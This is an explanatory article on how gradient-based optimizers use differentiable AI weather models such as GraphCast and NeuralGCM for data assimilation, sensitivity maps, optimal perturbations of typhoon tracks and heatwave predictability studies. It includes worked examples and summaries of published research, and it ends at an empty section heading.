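# Learned weather models inside optimizers: data assimilation, storm design, planning, and where the goal lies

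## What is a differentiable weather model, and what does an optimizer add to it?

A weather emulator is a forecasting model that has learned, wholly or partly from records of past weather, how the atmosphere changes over time. It takes the present state (temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a grid around the globe) and computes a later one. It does not rank outcomes or choose actions. Most emulators are also differentiable, which means software can calculate gradients, or how much each number in the forecast would change if a number in the starting state changed slightly. An optimizer searches for the inputs that score best on some objective, and it can use these gradients to look for a starting state that leads to a chosen kind of weather. Researchers use such searches to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, find the regions where small errors most reduce a forecast's accuracy,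 construct storms that never happened, and study whether real storms might be steered. Other searches, such as those that plan power production, ship routes and balloon flights, use forecasts but don't need gradients.

### Learning from the archive

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a fully learned emulator from Google DeepMind. The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state holds 227 variables at about a million grid points, or about 235 million numbers. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds its output back into the network, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps, which run in less than a minute on a single specialised chip.

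Training sets the network's 36.7 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how inputs become outputs. The team used ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather on a grid) produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, or ECMWF. They drew starting dates from the years 1979 to 2017, let the network forecast, and compared each forecast with the ERA5 state for the same hour. The penalty was a weighted squared error:

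$$L(w) = \text{average of } c \times (\text{forecast}_w - \text{ERA5})^2$$

$w$ stands for the network's weights and $c$ for a fixed number that sets how much an error counts for a given variable, height and place. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights to lower $L$. The network forecast a single step for the first 300,000 updates. Over the last 11,000, the team lengthened the forecast from two steps to twelve, or three days.

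The choice of $c$ affected where GraphCast was accurate. Lam and colleagues gave pressures of 50 hectopascals and below only 0.66% of the total weight. GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast on about 90% of 1,380 test targets, but the targets where it did not were disproportionately in the stratosphere, where errors had the least weight.

This procedure does not reward one kind of weather over another. For a hurricane in the archive, forecasting landfall lowers the penalty if the storm struck the coast and raises it if the storm stayed at sea. Forecasts cannot change the archive, so training can lower the penalty only by bringing them closer to the record. In the multi-step stage of training, an early forecast does affect later ones, but each step still has to match its own fixed entry in ERA5.

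Training does introduce another kind of bias, which affects how forecasts look when the weather is uncertain. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 20 units at one of two places, with even odds. A forecast that commits to one place has a squared error of zero half the time and 800 the other half, for an average of 400. A forecast of 10 units at both places describes a storm that cannot happen, but its squared error is always 200. Squared error therefore favours the blurred forecast, and Lam and colleagues found that training on longer forecasts made GraphCast's output blurrier at long range. The remedy is to change the penalty. The US National Weather Service runs a fine-tuned GraphCast called AIGFS. According to its *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026), in July 2026 it replaced squared error at grid points with a penalty on errors in the wave patterns that make up each field, partly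 to reduce blurring. Both penalties score the accuracy of a forecast, and neither favours calm weather over violent weather.

### Hybrids, and who runs these models

GraphCast contains no equations of motion. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduces a hybrid, NeuralGCM. Its dynamical core solves the equations for large-scale flow and heat, as conventional models do, while a neural network computes the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation, one vertical column of air at a time. GraphCast advances six hours per step, whereas NeuralGCM's network typically updates its contribution every 30 minutes of simulated time, and the solver takes several steps between updates.

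Earlier hybrids mostly trained the network on its own and then inserted it into the solver, and the combination could become unstable or drift. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the solver in JAX, a Python library that computes derivatives automatically, so they could train the network while it was connected to the physics. They ran the whole model forward for six hours to five days and passed the error back through hundreds of steps to the network's weights. The single-forecast version of NeuralGCM has a more elaborate penalty than GraphCast, with one term for a realistic amount of fine detail and another against persistent bias, but every term compares a forecast with ERA5, so training doesn't favour any particular kind of weather here either. A later search through a hybrid differs from one through a purely learned model because part of the path from input to forecast consists of physical equations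 that training could not change.

Some forecasting centres now routinely run emulators alongside physics-based models. ECMWF has run its own, AIFS, operationally since 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025), and launched version 2 on 12 May 2026 together with an upgrade of its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIGFS runs four times a day on about 0.3% of the computing that its physics-based counterpart needs. The Met Office is more reserved, and its *Exploring future forecasting* describes AI models as a complement to the physics-based prediction on which its forecasts rest.

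### One gradient for learning, another for searching

The gradient of an objective measures how much the objective changes when each number it depends on changes slightly. A weather model's forecast depends on two sets of numbers, the model's weights and its inputs. A model with one weight and one input is enough to show the difference between them.

Let $x$ be today's temperature anomaly, the departure from normal for the date. The model forecasts tomorrow's anomaly as $wx$, with $w = 2$. Today's anomaly is 1, so the forecast is 2.

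Training adjusts the weight $w$. Suppose that in the archive a day with an anomaly of 1 came before a day with an anomaly of 3. With $w = 2$, the squared error is $(w \cdot 1 - 3)^2 = 1$, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is $-2$, so raising $w$ lowers the error. A gradient descent step with a step size of 0.05 moves $w$ from 2 to 2.1, and the model now fits that pair of days slightly better.

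For a search, freeze the weight at 2 and suppose that somebody wants an anomaly of 3 tomorrow. The objective is now a function of the input:

$$J(x) = (2x - 3)^2, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dx} = 4(2x - 3)$$

At $x = 1$ the gradient is $-4$. The same step size of 0.05 moves the input to $1 - 0.05 \times (-4) = 1.2$, the forecast rises to 2.4, and the squared error drops from 1 to 0.36. At the new point the gradient is $-2.4$, so the next step moves the input to 1.32 and the forecast to 2.64. With more steps, the input converges to 1.5, where the forecast is exactly 3.

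The two calculations are easy to confuse because their arithmetic is nearly identical, but the search adds no knowledge of the weather. It leaves the model's rule unchanged, today's anomaly is still 1, and 1.5 describes a different today. The use of that number depends on where the 3 came from. If a thermometer measured the 3, then 1.5 is a revised estimate of the day before. 4D-Var, the method ECMWF uses to find the starting state of its forecasts, rests on the same idea. If the 3 is only a wish, then 1.5 is the anomaly today would need to have for tomorrow's to reach 3.

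If the target is changed to $-3$, the gradient at $x = 1$ becomes $+20$. The first step then lowers the input to 0, and the search ends at $-1.5$. The predictor is identical in both cases. In real searches, designers usually add a penalty for moving away from the actual starting state, because an unconstrained search may reach weather that no atmosphere could produce. With a penalty of $4(x-1)^2$, the search for an anomaly of 3 stops at an input of 1.25 and a forecast of 2.5, halfway from the initial forecast of 2 to the target.

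### Adjoints, by hand and by machine

The gradient takes a line of algebra when there is one input, but with hundreds of millions it requires an adjoint, the calculation that carries the gradient of a forecast result back to the initial state. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, contrasts this with the older practice of changing something in the initial state, rerunning the model and comparing the two forecasts. That comparison shows how one particular change affects every feature of the forecast, whereas an adjoint shows how every small change affects one chosen feature.

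It does this by applying the chain rule from the last step to the first. In the one-number model, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the forecast is $2(2-3) = -2$. Multiplying by the model's own derivative, which is 2, gives the $-4$ found above. For a forecast of many variables $y$ from many inputs $x$, the model's derivative is a matrix $M$ that holds the effect of each input on each output, and the backward calculation multiplies by its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

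$$\nabla_x J = M^{T}\, \nabla_y J$$

The simulated weather never runs backwards here. Only the gradient does.

Chrust and Massart's lecture notes for ECMWF's training course, *Tangent Linear and Adjoint Models for Variational Data Assimilation*, put the state of ECMWF's physics-based model at about a billion numbers. Estimating the gradient by changing those numbers one at a time would take a billion extra runs, each lasting minutes on a supercomputer. At one minute each, run one after another, they would take about 1,900 years. For the objective that 4D-Var minimises, one forward run and one backward run give the whole gradient with roughly 3.5 times the computation of the forecast alone.

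Physics-based models had adjoints decades before anybody trained an emulator, but programmers had to write them by hand. Conventional models are large programs that were not built to compute their own derivatives. Kochkov and colleagues counted 376,578 lines of code in FV3, the US atmospheric model, compared with 5,417 in GraphCast. Programmers went through the model code, wrote the derivative of each statement, then wrote the transposed statements in reverse order. Chrust and Massart list common mistakes, including loops that run in the wrong direction and lines that overwrite a running total instead of adding to it. Clouds and convection are harder to differentiate because they switch on and off abruptly, and abrupt switches have no useful derivative. ECMWF uses a simplified, smoothed version of those processes in the adjoint, so the gradient it computes is close but not identical to that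 of the full forecast model.

Automatic differentiation does the same work by machine. Libraries such as JAX and PyTorch record each elementary operation as a program runs, then work backward through the record, applying the chain rule to the known derivative of each operation. Developers of emulators already use this to train their models. To get the gradient with respect to the starting state, they continue the backward pass to the inputs and keep the weights fixed. Hakim (2026) argues in *Using Adjoints of AI-based Weather Models to Study Predictability and Extreme Events* that this is the next phase of the AI revolution in forecasting, because adjoints once existed for a limited set of models and served mainly data assimilation, whereas any AI weather model now supplies one.

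The library needs extra memory to store intermediate results from the whole forward run, or extra computation to recompute them on the way back. Chrust and Massart still recommend hand-written or tool-generated adjoints for production systems. Tools such as TAPENADE can also differentiate Fortran code, so old and new models differ less in this respect than it may sound.

A harder limit is that a gradient is accurate only near the point where it was computed. Chrust and Massart illustrate this with the Lorenz system, a three-variable toy model of chaos. Over 5 time steps, the linear approximation works for every size of disturbance they try. Over 50 steps it works only for disturbances below a thousandth, and over 500 steps it fails. Searches through emulators partly avoid this problem by taking small optimization steps and recomputing the gradient each time, which is practical because running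 the emulator forward takes so little compute.

### Predictor, objective, search procedure, actuator

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) ran such a search on Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Nova Scotia in September 2022. They started NeuralGCM from the ERA5 state two days before and wrote an objective that was lower when the model forecast a deep low near where Hurricane Sandy came ashore in the United States in 2012. The objective also penalised large changes to the starting state and noisy behaviour in the first hour. They then used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to adjust the starting state 1,000 times while keeping the model's weights fixed.

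Four parts are enough to describe this system and the others that use a weather model. The predictor, here NeuralGCM, maps a present state to a forecast. The objective, which Hakim and Agrawal wrote, is the number to lower or raise. The search procedure, or optimizer, is Adam, which uses gradients. Some search procedures don't need gradients, such as a program that scores a list of candidate ship routes against a forecast. The actuator is whatever puts the result into effect, such as a bid in an electricity market, a ship's course or a balloon's altitude control. The Fiona experiment had no actuator, and its result was a file describing an atmosphere slightly different from the real one of 22 September 2022.

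NeuralGCM was also produced by a search with an objective, which was to reduce error against an archive. Once trained, it gives the same forecast from the same state, whatever the forecast is for. The Fiona search, which uses NeuralGCM, keeps adjusting the starting state to bring the forecast closer to a particular storm in a particular place, and editing one line of the objective redirects it to a different storm. The objective and Adam could not do this without NeuralGCM, which is needed to tell which starting states lead to the storm. Whether the whole system has a goal, even if the predictor has none, depends partly on what it takes to have a goal, for which there are several competing tests, and partly on whether anything is connected to the output.

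## How do a weather model's gradients recover the current state of the atmosphere?

A forecast has to start from a complete description of the atmosphere, but observations don't provide one. Weather stations, ships, aircraft and satellites report from scattered places, and many instruments measure something other than the temperatures and winds a model needs. Forecasting centres fill the gaps through data assimilation, which combines the observations with a short forecast made from the previous estimate of the atmosphere's state. Meteorologists call the new estimate an analysis. ECMWF produces its analyses with 4D-Var (*From observations to forecasts*, ECMWF, 2026). According to ECMWF's *Annual Seminar 2026*, data assimilation provides both the states from which data-driven models start and the data on which they train.

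### The cost function

4D-Var looks for the starting state $x_0$ whose forecast best fits the observations spread over a time window. Chrust and Massart write its objective, or cost function, as

$$J(x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 - x_b)^T B^{-1}(x_0 - x_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(H_i(M_i(x_0)) - y_i\big)^T R_i^{-1}\big(H_i(M_i(x_0)) - y_i\big)$$

The first term measures the distance from the background $x_b$, a short forecast that carries information from earlier observations. The second measures the distance from the new observations $y_i$. $M_i$ runs the model from the start of the window to the time of observation $i$, and $H_i$ converts the model's state into the reading an instrument would give in that state. For a barometer on a hillside, $H_i$ interpolates between grid points and adjusts the pressure to the station's height.

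$B$ and $R_i$ are the error covariance matrices for the background and the observations. Their diagonals hold the expected squared size of each error, and the other entries record which errors tend to occur together. The formula uses the inverses of these matrices, so an instrument with errors twice as large gets a quarter of the weight. Suppose the background pressures in two neighbouring towns each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Only the first town has a barometer, also with an error variance of 1, and it reads 2 units above the background. The best estimate raises the pressure by 1 unit in the first town and by 0.5 in the second. Correlations between pressure and wind errors let a pressure reading correct the wind in the same way. ECMWF's state has far too many variables to write out $B$ in full, and approximating it well is much of what makes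 conventional 4D-Var difficult.

*ADDA* (Frion, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from Bayes' theorem, assuming that all the errors follow bell curves. The probability of a state is then a product of bell curves, and its negative logarithm is a sum of squares. The state with the lowest $J$ is therefore the most probable one, given the background and the observations. If every starting state were equally probable beforehand, the background term would vanish.

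### One cycle, step by step

The one-number model from the previous section forecasts tomorrow's temperature anomaly as twice today's. Let the background for today be 1, let tomorrow's thermometer read 3, and give both an error variance of 1. Once the reading is in, the cost of a candidate value $x$ for the day before is

$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2x-3)^2$$

The search begins at the background. The forward run takes 1 to a forecast of 2, which is 1 too low. The backward pass multiplies this error of $-1$ by the model's derivative, 2, and obtains a gradient of $-2$. The background term adds nothing yet, because the search has not moved. The update goes against the gradient, so a step size of 0.05 raises the estimate to 1.1, and the program runs the forecast again. The gradient at any point is

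$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = (x-1) + 2(2x-3) = 5x - 7$$

The gradient reaches zero at $x = 1.4$, where the forecast is 2.8. Fitting the thermometer exactly would take $x = 1.5$, but the background pulls the estimate lower. The estimate is still above 1.25, the midpoint between the background and the exact fit, because the model doubles anomalies. An error of one unit in tomorrow's reading corresponds to only half a unit in today's anomaly, so the reading constrains today's value more tightly than the background does.

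The previous section's search for a desired anomaly also penalized leaving the starting point, but the size of that penalty was a free choice. In 4D-Var, the weights are estimates of the typical errors of forecasts and thermometers, and forecasters can check these estimates against later observations.

With a full model, the forward run covers the whole window and leaves a misfit at every observation time. The adjoint starts from the last misfit and carries it backward, adding the earlier ones as it reaches them:

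$$\nabla J = B^{-1}(x_0 - x_b) + \sum_i M_i^T H_i^T R_i^{-1}\big(H_i(M_i(x_0)) - y_i\big)$$

Here $M_i^T$ and $H_i^T$ are the transposed derivatives of the model and of the conversion to instrument readings. When the search stops, the model runs forward from the analysis to produce the background for the next window.

### The version in daily service

ECMWF doesn't have the computing time to repeat this loop hundreds of times with its full model, so it uses an incremental form, which Chrust and Massart describe. The full model runs once at high resolution to find the misfits. A linearised model at lower resolution, which needs less computation, then finds the correction that would reduce them most. The centre adds this correction to the starting state, runs the full model again and linearises around the new forecast. It runs four of these outer loops for each analysis.

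The window is 12 hours long. Strong-constraint 4D-Var, the simplest version, assumes a perfect model and adjusts only the starting state. ECMWF uses a weak-constraint version that also estimates some of the model's error. A set of parallel assimilations gives the expected size of the background's errors. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes how the latest version of the physics-based system, which ECMWF has run since May 2026, lets the estimated bias vary through the window to follow the daily cycle of heating and cooling. This improved the fit near the ground enough for ECMWF to assimilate two-metre temperatures from the full 12 hours, where it had previously used only the first six. The typical gap between these temperatures and the first forecast of each new cycle shrank by 3%.

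The gradients in this system come from the adjoint of a physics-based model. ECMWF's emulator, AIFS, only forecasts from the finished analysis. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* notes that current operational machine-learned systems still rely on "classic" data assimilation. Using a learned model's gradients to find the atmosphere's state is still at the research stage.

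### Three months of weather from barometers

The most ambitious of these searches uses real observations and a global model. In *Long-Window 4DVar for Reanalysis Using a Differentiable Weather Model*, Hakim, Whitaker and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the whole atmosphere from surface pressure alone. They compared their result with the Twentieth Century Reanalysis version 3, which assimilates the same observations with an ensemble Kalman filter. The filter needs no gradients because it runs many forecasts and uses their differences to estimate how errors in one place or variable relate to errors in another.

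Hakim and colleagues left out the background term and its covariance matrix. They expected a long window to make the term unnecessary, and the one-number model shows why. The starting anomaly $x$ doubles each day, so the forecast after four days is $16x$. A reading of 24 on the fourth day corresponds to a start of 1.5. With a background of 1 and equal error variances, the estimate is 1.498, compared with 1.4 for the one-day window, so the background now has almost no influence. They cite Fisher and Auvinen, who found that ECMWF's own analysis retains practically nothing from observations more than three days old.

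This argument applies to disturbances that grow, but others die out within hours and do not affect later observations. Without a background term, little prevents the search from adding these to the starting state. Hakim and colleagues therefore added a penalty on rapid change during the model's first time step. The only other term in their objective was the misfit to the barometer readings.

The predictor was the deterministic version of NeuralGCM on a coarse grid of 2.8 degrees, or about 300 kilometres at the equator. Ships, buoys and land stations provided 6,000 to 12,000 pressure readings every three hours. The assumed error was 1 hectopascal on land and 1.6 at sea, and larger for stations whose height did not match the model's terrain. Each analysis took 50 iterations. In each iteration, the program ran NeuralGCM through the time window, used automatic differentiation to calculate how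 changes to the starting state would affect the mismatch with the readings, and adjusted that state with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. After each analysis, it moved the window forward six hours and started again from the new estimate. It did this 360 times from 1 January 2015, with windows of two to seven days in separate experiments. One pass through a four-day window took four to five seconds on a single graphics processor, so the optimization for all three months would take about a day.

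Successive windows overlapped, so the program used most observations many times. In conventional 4D-Var, reusing observations would count the same evidence twice, once through the background and once directly. Without a background term, the previous estimate only sets where the search starts, and the objective doesn't penalize moving away from it.

The team judged the results by the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up, which shows the large-scale pattern of the weather. They measured its error against ERA5 in the Northern Hemisphere poleward of 20 degrees:

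| Estimate | Typical error in 500-hPa height | Compared with the Twentieth Century Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Twentieth Century Reanalysis | 23.92 m | – |
| Four-day window, 24 hours after its start | 10.65 m | about 55% lower |
| Four-day window, at its end | 14.7 m | about 38% lower |

The last row is the fairer comparison because neither method has later observations to use at the end of the window. For the first day, the gradient-based search uses three days of later observations, which the Kalman filter does not. The search was still more accurate in the last row, even though its grid was much coarser than the older reanalysis's grid of about 0.75 degrees. The four-day analyses were at least as accurate as the reanalysis throughout the three months.

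The method also recovered quantities that barometers do not measure. East-west winds were closer to ERA5 throughout the lower atmosphere and especially in the lower stratosphere. The team set the gradients for moisture to zero, so the search could not adjust moisture directly and only the model's forecasts carried it from one window to the next. After three months, the map of atmospheric water vapour still had most of the large features in ERA5.

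Errors rose again when the window grew beyond four days. Hakim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that they treated NeuralGCM as perfect. Suppose that real anomalies grow by a factor of 2.1 a day, while the model uses 2, and that the true starting anomaly is 1.5. A search without a background term recovers 1.575 from an exact reading after one day, but 1.82 from an exact reading after four days. Observations over a longer window reveal more about the starting state, but the model's error also has more time to grow, and the search compensates by wrongly adjusting the starting state. A weak-constraint version might help. The second possible reason is that misfits are largest late in a long window, so the search may concentrate on reducing these and fit the earlier days less well. Lengthening the window gradually during the search might avoid this. The team has not yet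 tested either remedy.

Fitting the observations more closely could make the estimate worse. When the penalty on rapid change was cut to a tenth of its usual value, the typical gap between the analysis at the start of the window and the barometer readings fell from 1.01 to 0.96 hectopascals, but the error in 500-hPa height at that moment was larger. The search had found short-lived disturbances that improved the pressure estimates at the stations but worsened the estimates for the unobserved air above them.

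ERA5 is a strong benchmark because it draws on satellites, balloons and aircraft as well as barometers, but it is not independent of this experiment. It supplied the sea-surface temperatures, the sea ice and the starting state, and NeuralGCM learned its corrections from it. NeuralGCM may therefore share any systematic bias in ERA5, which would give the new analyses an unfair advantage over a reanalysis built on a different model when both are compared with ERA5. The starting state matters little after three months, and a shared bias seems unlikely to explain a 38% gap, but a comparison with balloon measurements that neither of the two reanalyses used would show how much of the gap is real.

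The experiment's stability is notable because an earlier attempt with similar observations had failed. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) ran learned models in an 80-forecast ensemble Kalman filter. GraphCast, two other pure emulators and a finer-grid deterministic NeuralGCM all became unstable within four weeks. Only a version of NeuralGCM with built-in random variation kept running, with errors at least 20% larger than those of a physics-based model. The filter depends on small differences between forecasts growing realistically over six hours, and in the emulators they did not. When the team changed the starting state by assimilating one pressure reading, the physics-based model produced the expected wave spreading out from that point, but GraphCast produced none. Noise also built up at small scales with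 every cycle. Filtering it out stabilised GraphCast but left its errors at more than twice those of the physics-based model.

The improvement can't be attributed to the gradients alone, because the two studies also differ in their window, grid and treatment of noise. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (2024) documents unphysical behaviour in learned gradients. The long window probably helps because the whole forecast has to fit several days of readings, so the search depends less on the model's first six hours.

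### Faster searches and learned parts

AdamW needed 50 passes per analysis partly because a gradient gives the direction of a step but not its length. The second derivative, which for many variables is a matrix called the Hessian, helps determine the length. In the one-number example it is 5, and dividing the first gradient of $-2$ by 5 gives a step of 0.4, which takes the estimate from 1 directly to the answer of 1.4. Computing the full Hessian of a large model takes too much computation. Solvik, Penny and Hoyer (2024), in *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation*, keep only the parts that don't require running the model, and shrink the steps by a tuned factor to compensate. In the example, this changes the second derivative from 5 to 2. If the factor starts at 0.5 and halves at each step, the estimate goes from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.44 and 1.43.

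Solvik and colleagues tested the method on Lorenz-96, a toy model of weather around a circle of latitude, and on simplified two-layer atmospheres with up to 8,192 grid values. It was about as accurate as conventional 4D-Var, and in the two-layer tests it ran about ten times faster. They had not optimised the conventional version as a forecasting centre would, so the speed advantage may shrink in practice. In another test, they replaced the equations with a small learned model of a 20-variable system, and the method still reconstructed the system's path from noisy readings of half the variables.

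Gradients can also correct the forecasting model during assimilation. In the one-number model, a background of 1 and a reading of 3 could mean that the first day was warmer than the background or that the growth factor should be 3 instead of 2, and a single reading isn't enough to distinguish the two. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) face the same ambiguity in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, where they add a neural network to ECMWF's physics-based model to correct its errors as it runs. They fix the starting state at an existing analysis, so that only the network's 1.2 million weights can change to reduce the misfit.

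Farchi and colleagues first trained the network on consecutive 48-hour windows through ten months of 2024. Forecasts made along the way improved by more than 10% in some cases, but the network had already trained on observations from after those forecasts began. When the team froze the network at successive stages and tested it on 2025, its forecasts got steadily worse with more training, because it had been adapting to the weather of the moment. The team then drew windows from 2024 in random order and averaged the adjustments from eight at a time, much as developers train other neural networks. With this change, forecasts for 2025 improved as training went on. The simulated winds stayed realistically strong, so the gain did not come from blurring. The correction still made forecasts worse in the tropics, so the team switched it off between 30 degrees north and south. These experiments ran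 at reduced resolution, and the team presents the method as a possible future candidate for operational use.

Xiao, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks*, added a small neural network to the code of the China Meteorological Administration's operational global model, which runs four times a day. The network replaces the model's calculation of drag from atmospheric waves not caused by mountains. The researchers' software derives the network's adjoint automatically and passes it to the Fortran code that 4D-Var uses, so nobody has to rewrite the adjoint when the network changes. The combined model ran stably through ten-day forecasts, and after six hours its temperatures at 500 hectopascals differed from the original's by 0.013 degrees on average. Xiao and colleagues report no assimilation experiment with the network, and they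 do not state that the neural version runs in the daily forecasts.

In another line of research, ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP skips the search and forecasts directly from observations, without first producing an analysis. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that a related model reconstructed the weather of 1981 to 2022 in one working day. The reconstruction was smoother than ERA5 in places and underestimated the strength of hurricanes. ECMWF still regards conventional reanalyses as the reference for training AI models.

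### What the search is allowed to change

All the 4D-Var searches described here are meant to reduce the misfit to instrument readings taken before the search began. The optimizer can change the estimated starting state or, in the work of Farchi and colleagues, the weights of a correction, but it can't change the readings or the weather they measured.

A change in the estimated state of the atmosphere can change which readings are used. Hakim and colleagues discard a reading that differs from the forecast by more than four times its expected error, and ECMWF now repeats its selection of observations every time it reruns the full model. These checks are meant to catch faulty data. Because a hard cut-off has no useful derivative, the gradient does not push the search towards discarding readings that disagree with the estimate.

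## What do searches for sensitive regions and optimal perturbations find?

4D-Var uses gradients to fit a starting state to existing measurements. Meteorologists also use gradients to find which parts of today's atmosphere a particular forecast depends on most. For example, an error in the moisture near Japan can spoil a three-day rain forecast for Alaska, while the same error elsewhere may hardly affect it. This helps meteorologists decide where to take extra measurements. A related search, run after the event, tests how far ahead a model could have forecast the weather from a better starting state.

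### Sensitivity maps

A sensitivity map shows how much a small change at each point in the starting state would affect one chosen forecast result. If the result is $K$ and the starting value at point $i$ is $x_i$, the map's value at that point is $\partial K/\partial x_i$. A positive value means that a small increase in $x_i$ raises $K$. If the value is close to zero, a small error in $x_i$ has little effect on $K$, though it may affect other forecast results. An adjoint calculation produces the whole map at once.

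Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made such maps for Xynthia, a cyclone that killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010. They chose the energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead as the forecast result to study. They compared maps from SFNO, a learned emulator, with older ones from the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model. Both sets of maps showed sensitivity to a narrow band of moisture stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. When they lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, SFNO's sensitive areas moved west, as expected if the prevailing winds carry disturbances east.

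The team compared the maps by eye because the two models have different variables, grids and starting data. SFNO's map was coarser and showed a sensitivity high in the atmosphere for which the team knew of no physical reason. Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, report a broader check of more than 100 cases from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Maps from learned models and physics adjoints had a correlation of at least 0.7 for forecasts of about 48 hours. At 0.7, one map accounts for about half of the variation in the other, which is enough to trust the broad regions but not every detail.

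### The change that matters most

A gradient describes very small changes, but real errors in a starting state have a certain size, and errors in different places can reinforce each other. An optimal perturbation is the change to the starting state, within a set size, that most affects a chosen forecast result. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather*, use a version that Mu and others proposed in 2003, the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation:

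$$\max_{p}\; J(p) = \big\| M(x_0 + p) - M(x_0) \big\|_{D_1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \| p \|_{D_2} \le \delta$$

$M$ runs the forecast, $x_0$ is the starting state and $p$ is the change to it. The search can alter the atmosphere only inside region $D_2$, and it measures the effect inside region $D_1$. The problem is "conditional" because of the limit $\delta$, and "nonlinear" because $M$ is the full model, whereas older methods used a linear approximation.

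An example with two places shows the difference. Suppose changing the first by $a$ and the second by $b$ alters the forecast by $3a + b^2$. At the unchanged state, the gradient is 3 for the first place and 0 for the second, so a linear method puts the whole change in the first. This is the best choice if the limit on $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is 1. If the limit is 4, the linear answer of $a = 4$ alters the forecast by 12, but $a = 1.5$ and $b \approx 3.7$ alter it by 18.25. Most of that comes from the second place, where a sensitivity map would show zero.

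The program starts from a random change and runs the forecast with and without it. It then measures the difference between the two forecasts, computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the starting state, and takes a step that increases the difference. If the step goes past the limit, the program moves to the nearest permitted change. With a limit of 1, a step that lands on $(1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2, returns to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The start is random because the gradient for $b$ is $2b$, so a search that began with $b = 0$ would never change $b$. The search may still settle on a change that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

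Pu and colleagues ran 200 of these steps for each of twelve typhoons from 2020 to 2023, using FuXi, a learned emulator that had not trained on any of them. They wanted the change that would most displace the storm after five days, but a program cannot differentiate a storm's position directly, so their objective was the difference in wind, temperature and pressure, combined as energy, within a ten-degree box around the storm's forecast position. The search could adjust only winds and temperatures above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and $\delta$ matched the typical error of an analysis.

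For Typhoon Chanthu, the resulting change moved the five-day forecast position by more than 1,400 km, sending the storm west instead of north. The team added the same change to the starting state of WRF, a physics-based model that was not used in the search, and the forecast position again moved by more than 1,400 km. In both models and across the twelve storms, the optimized changes had larger effects than either random changes of the same size or the errors of FuXi's own 36-hour forecasts.

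This is good evidence that the search found something about typhoons and not just a quirk of FuXi. It doesn't show that these are the most damaging errors possible in WRF, because nobody ran the search in WRF. These errors are also far from typical, since FuXi's average five-day track error for the twelve storms was 272 km.

The size limit affected where the search made its changes, much as in the example with two places. At a quarter of the standard energy limit, the changes for Chanthu stayed mostly within 600 km of the storm and moved it less than 400 km. At twice the standard limit, they reached as far as western China, and the storm ended about 1,600 km off its original track. The sensitive region also differed between storms. For Chan-hom, changes near the core had the largest effect on the track, while for Maysak and Chanthu, changes in the distant surroundings mattered more.

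### A better forecast, with hindsight

The typhoon search compares two forecasts, so a forecaster could run it while the storm is still at sea. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) searched for the starting state whose forecast came closest to the actual weather, which requires observations of that weather.

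Vonich and Hakim studied the heatwave of June 2021, when parts of the Pacific Northwest were more than 25°C warmer than the June average. GraphCast's ten-day forecast, started from ERA5 on 20 June, put a trough of low pressure over the region, but a strong ridge of high pressure formed there instead. They used the same method as the Hurricane Fiona search, adjusting the starting state up to 100 times, but minimized GraphCast's training penalty, measured against ERA5. They set no explicit limit on the size of the change, but the search began at the ERA5 state and took small steps.

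Optimizing the forecast for the whole globe reduced the ten-day error over the Pacific Northwest by about 85%, and optimizing for that region alone reduced it by more than 90%. The optimization changed initial temperatures by at most 1°C and winds by at most 1 metre per second, which is comparable to the errors in observations and analyses. In a second experiment, starting on 1 June, optimization improved forecasts up to about 22.5 days ahead.

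An optimized starting state may correct errors in ERA5, or it may compensate for errors in GraphCast. To test which, Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather, a Huawei emulator with a different design, from the same state. Its forecast also changed from a trough to a ridge, although temperatures over eastern Washington and Oregon were still 3 to 5°C too low. The forecast barely changed when they removed spatial detail finer than about three degrees from the correction, so the improvement did not depend on tiny disturbances. They concluded that the search had mostly corrected errors in ERA5.

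None of this was a forecast. The objective included the weather up to 30 June, which nobody had on 20 June. The calculation resembles 4D-Var with a window so long that it covers the whole forecast, leaving no future to predict. It measures predictability, here whether any starting state close to the ERA5 one would have led GraphCast to the heatwave. (If the target were invented weather instead of the record, the same calculation would become a search for a chosen extreme.)

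### Beyond thirty days

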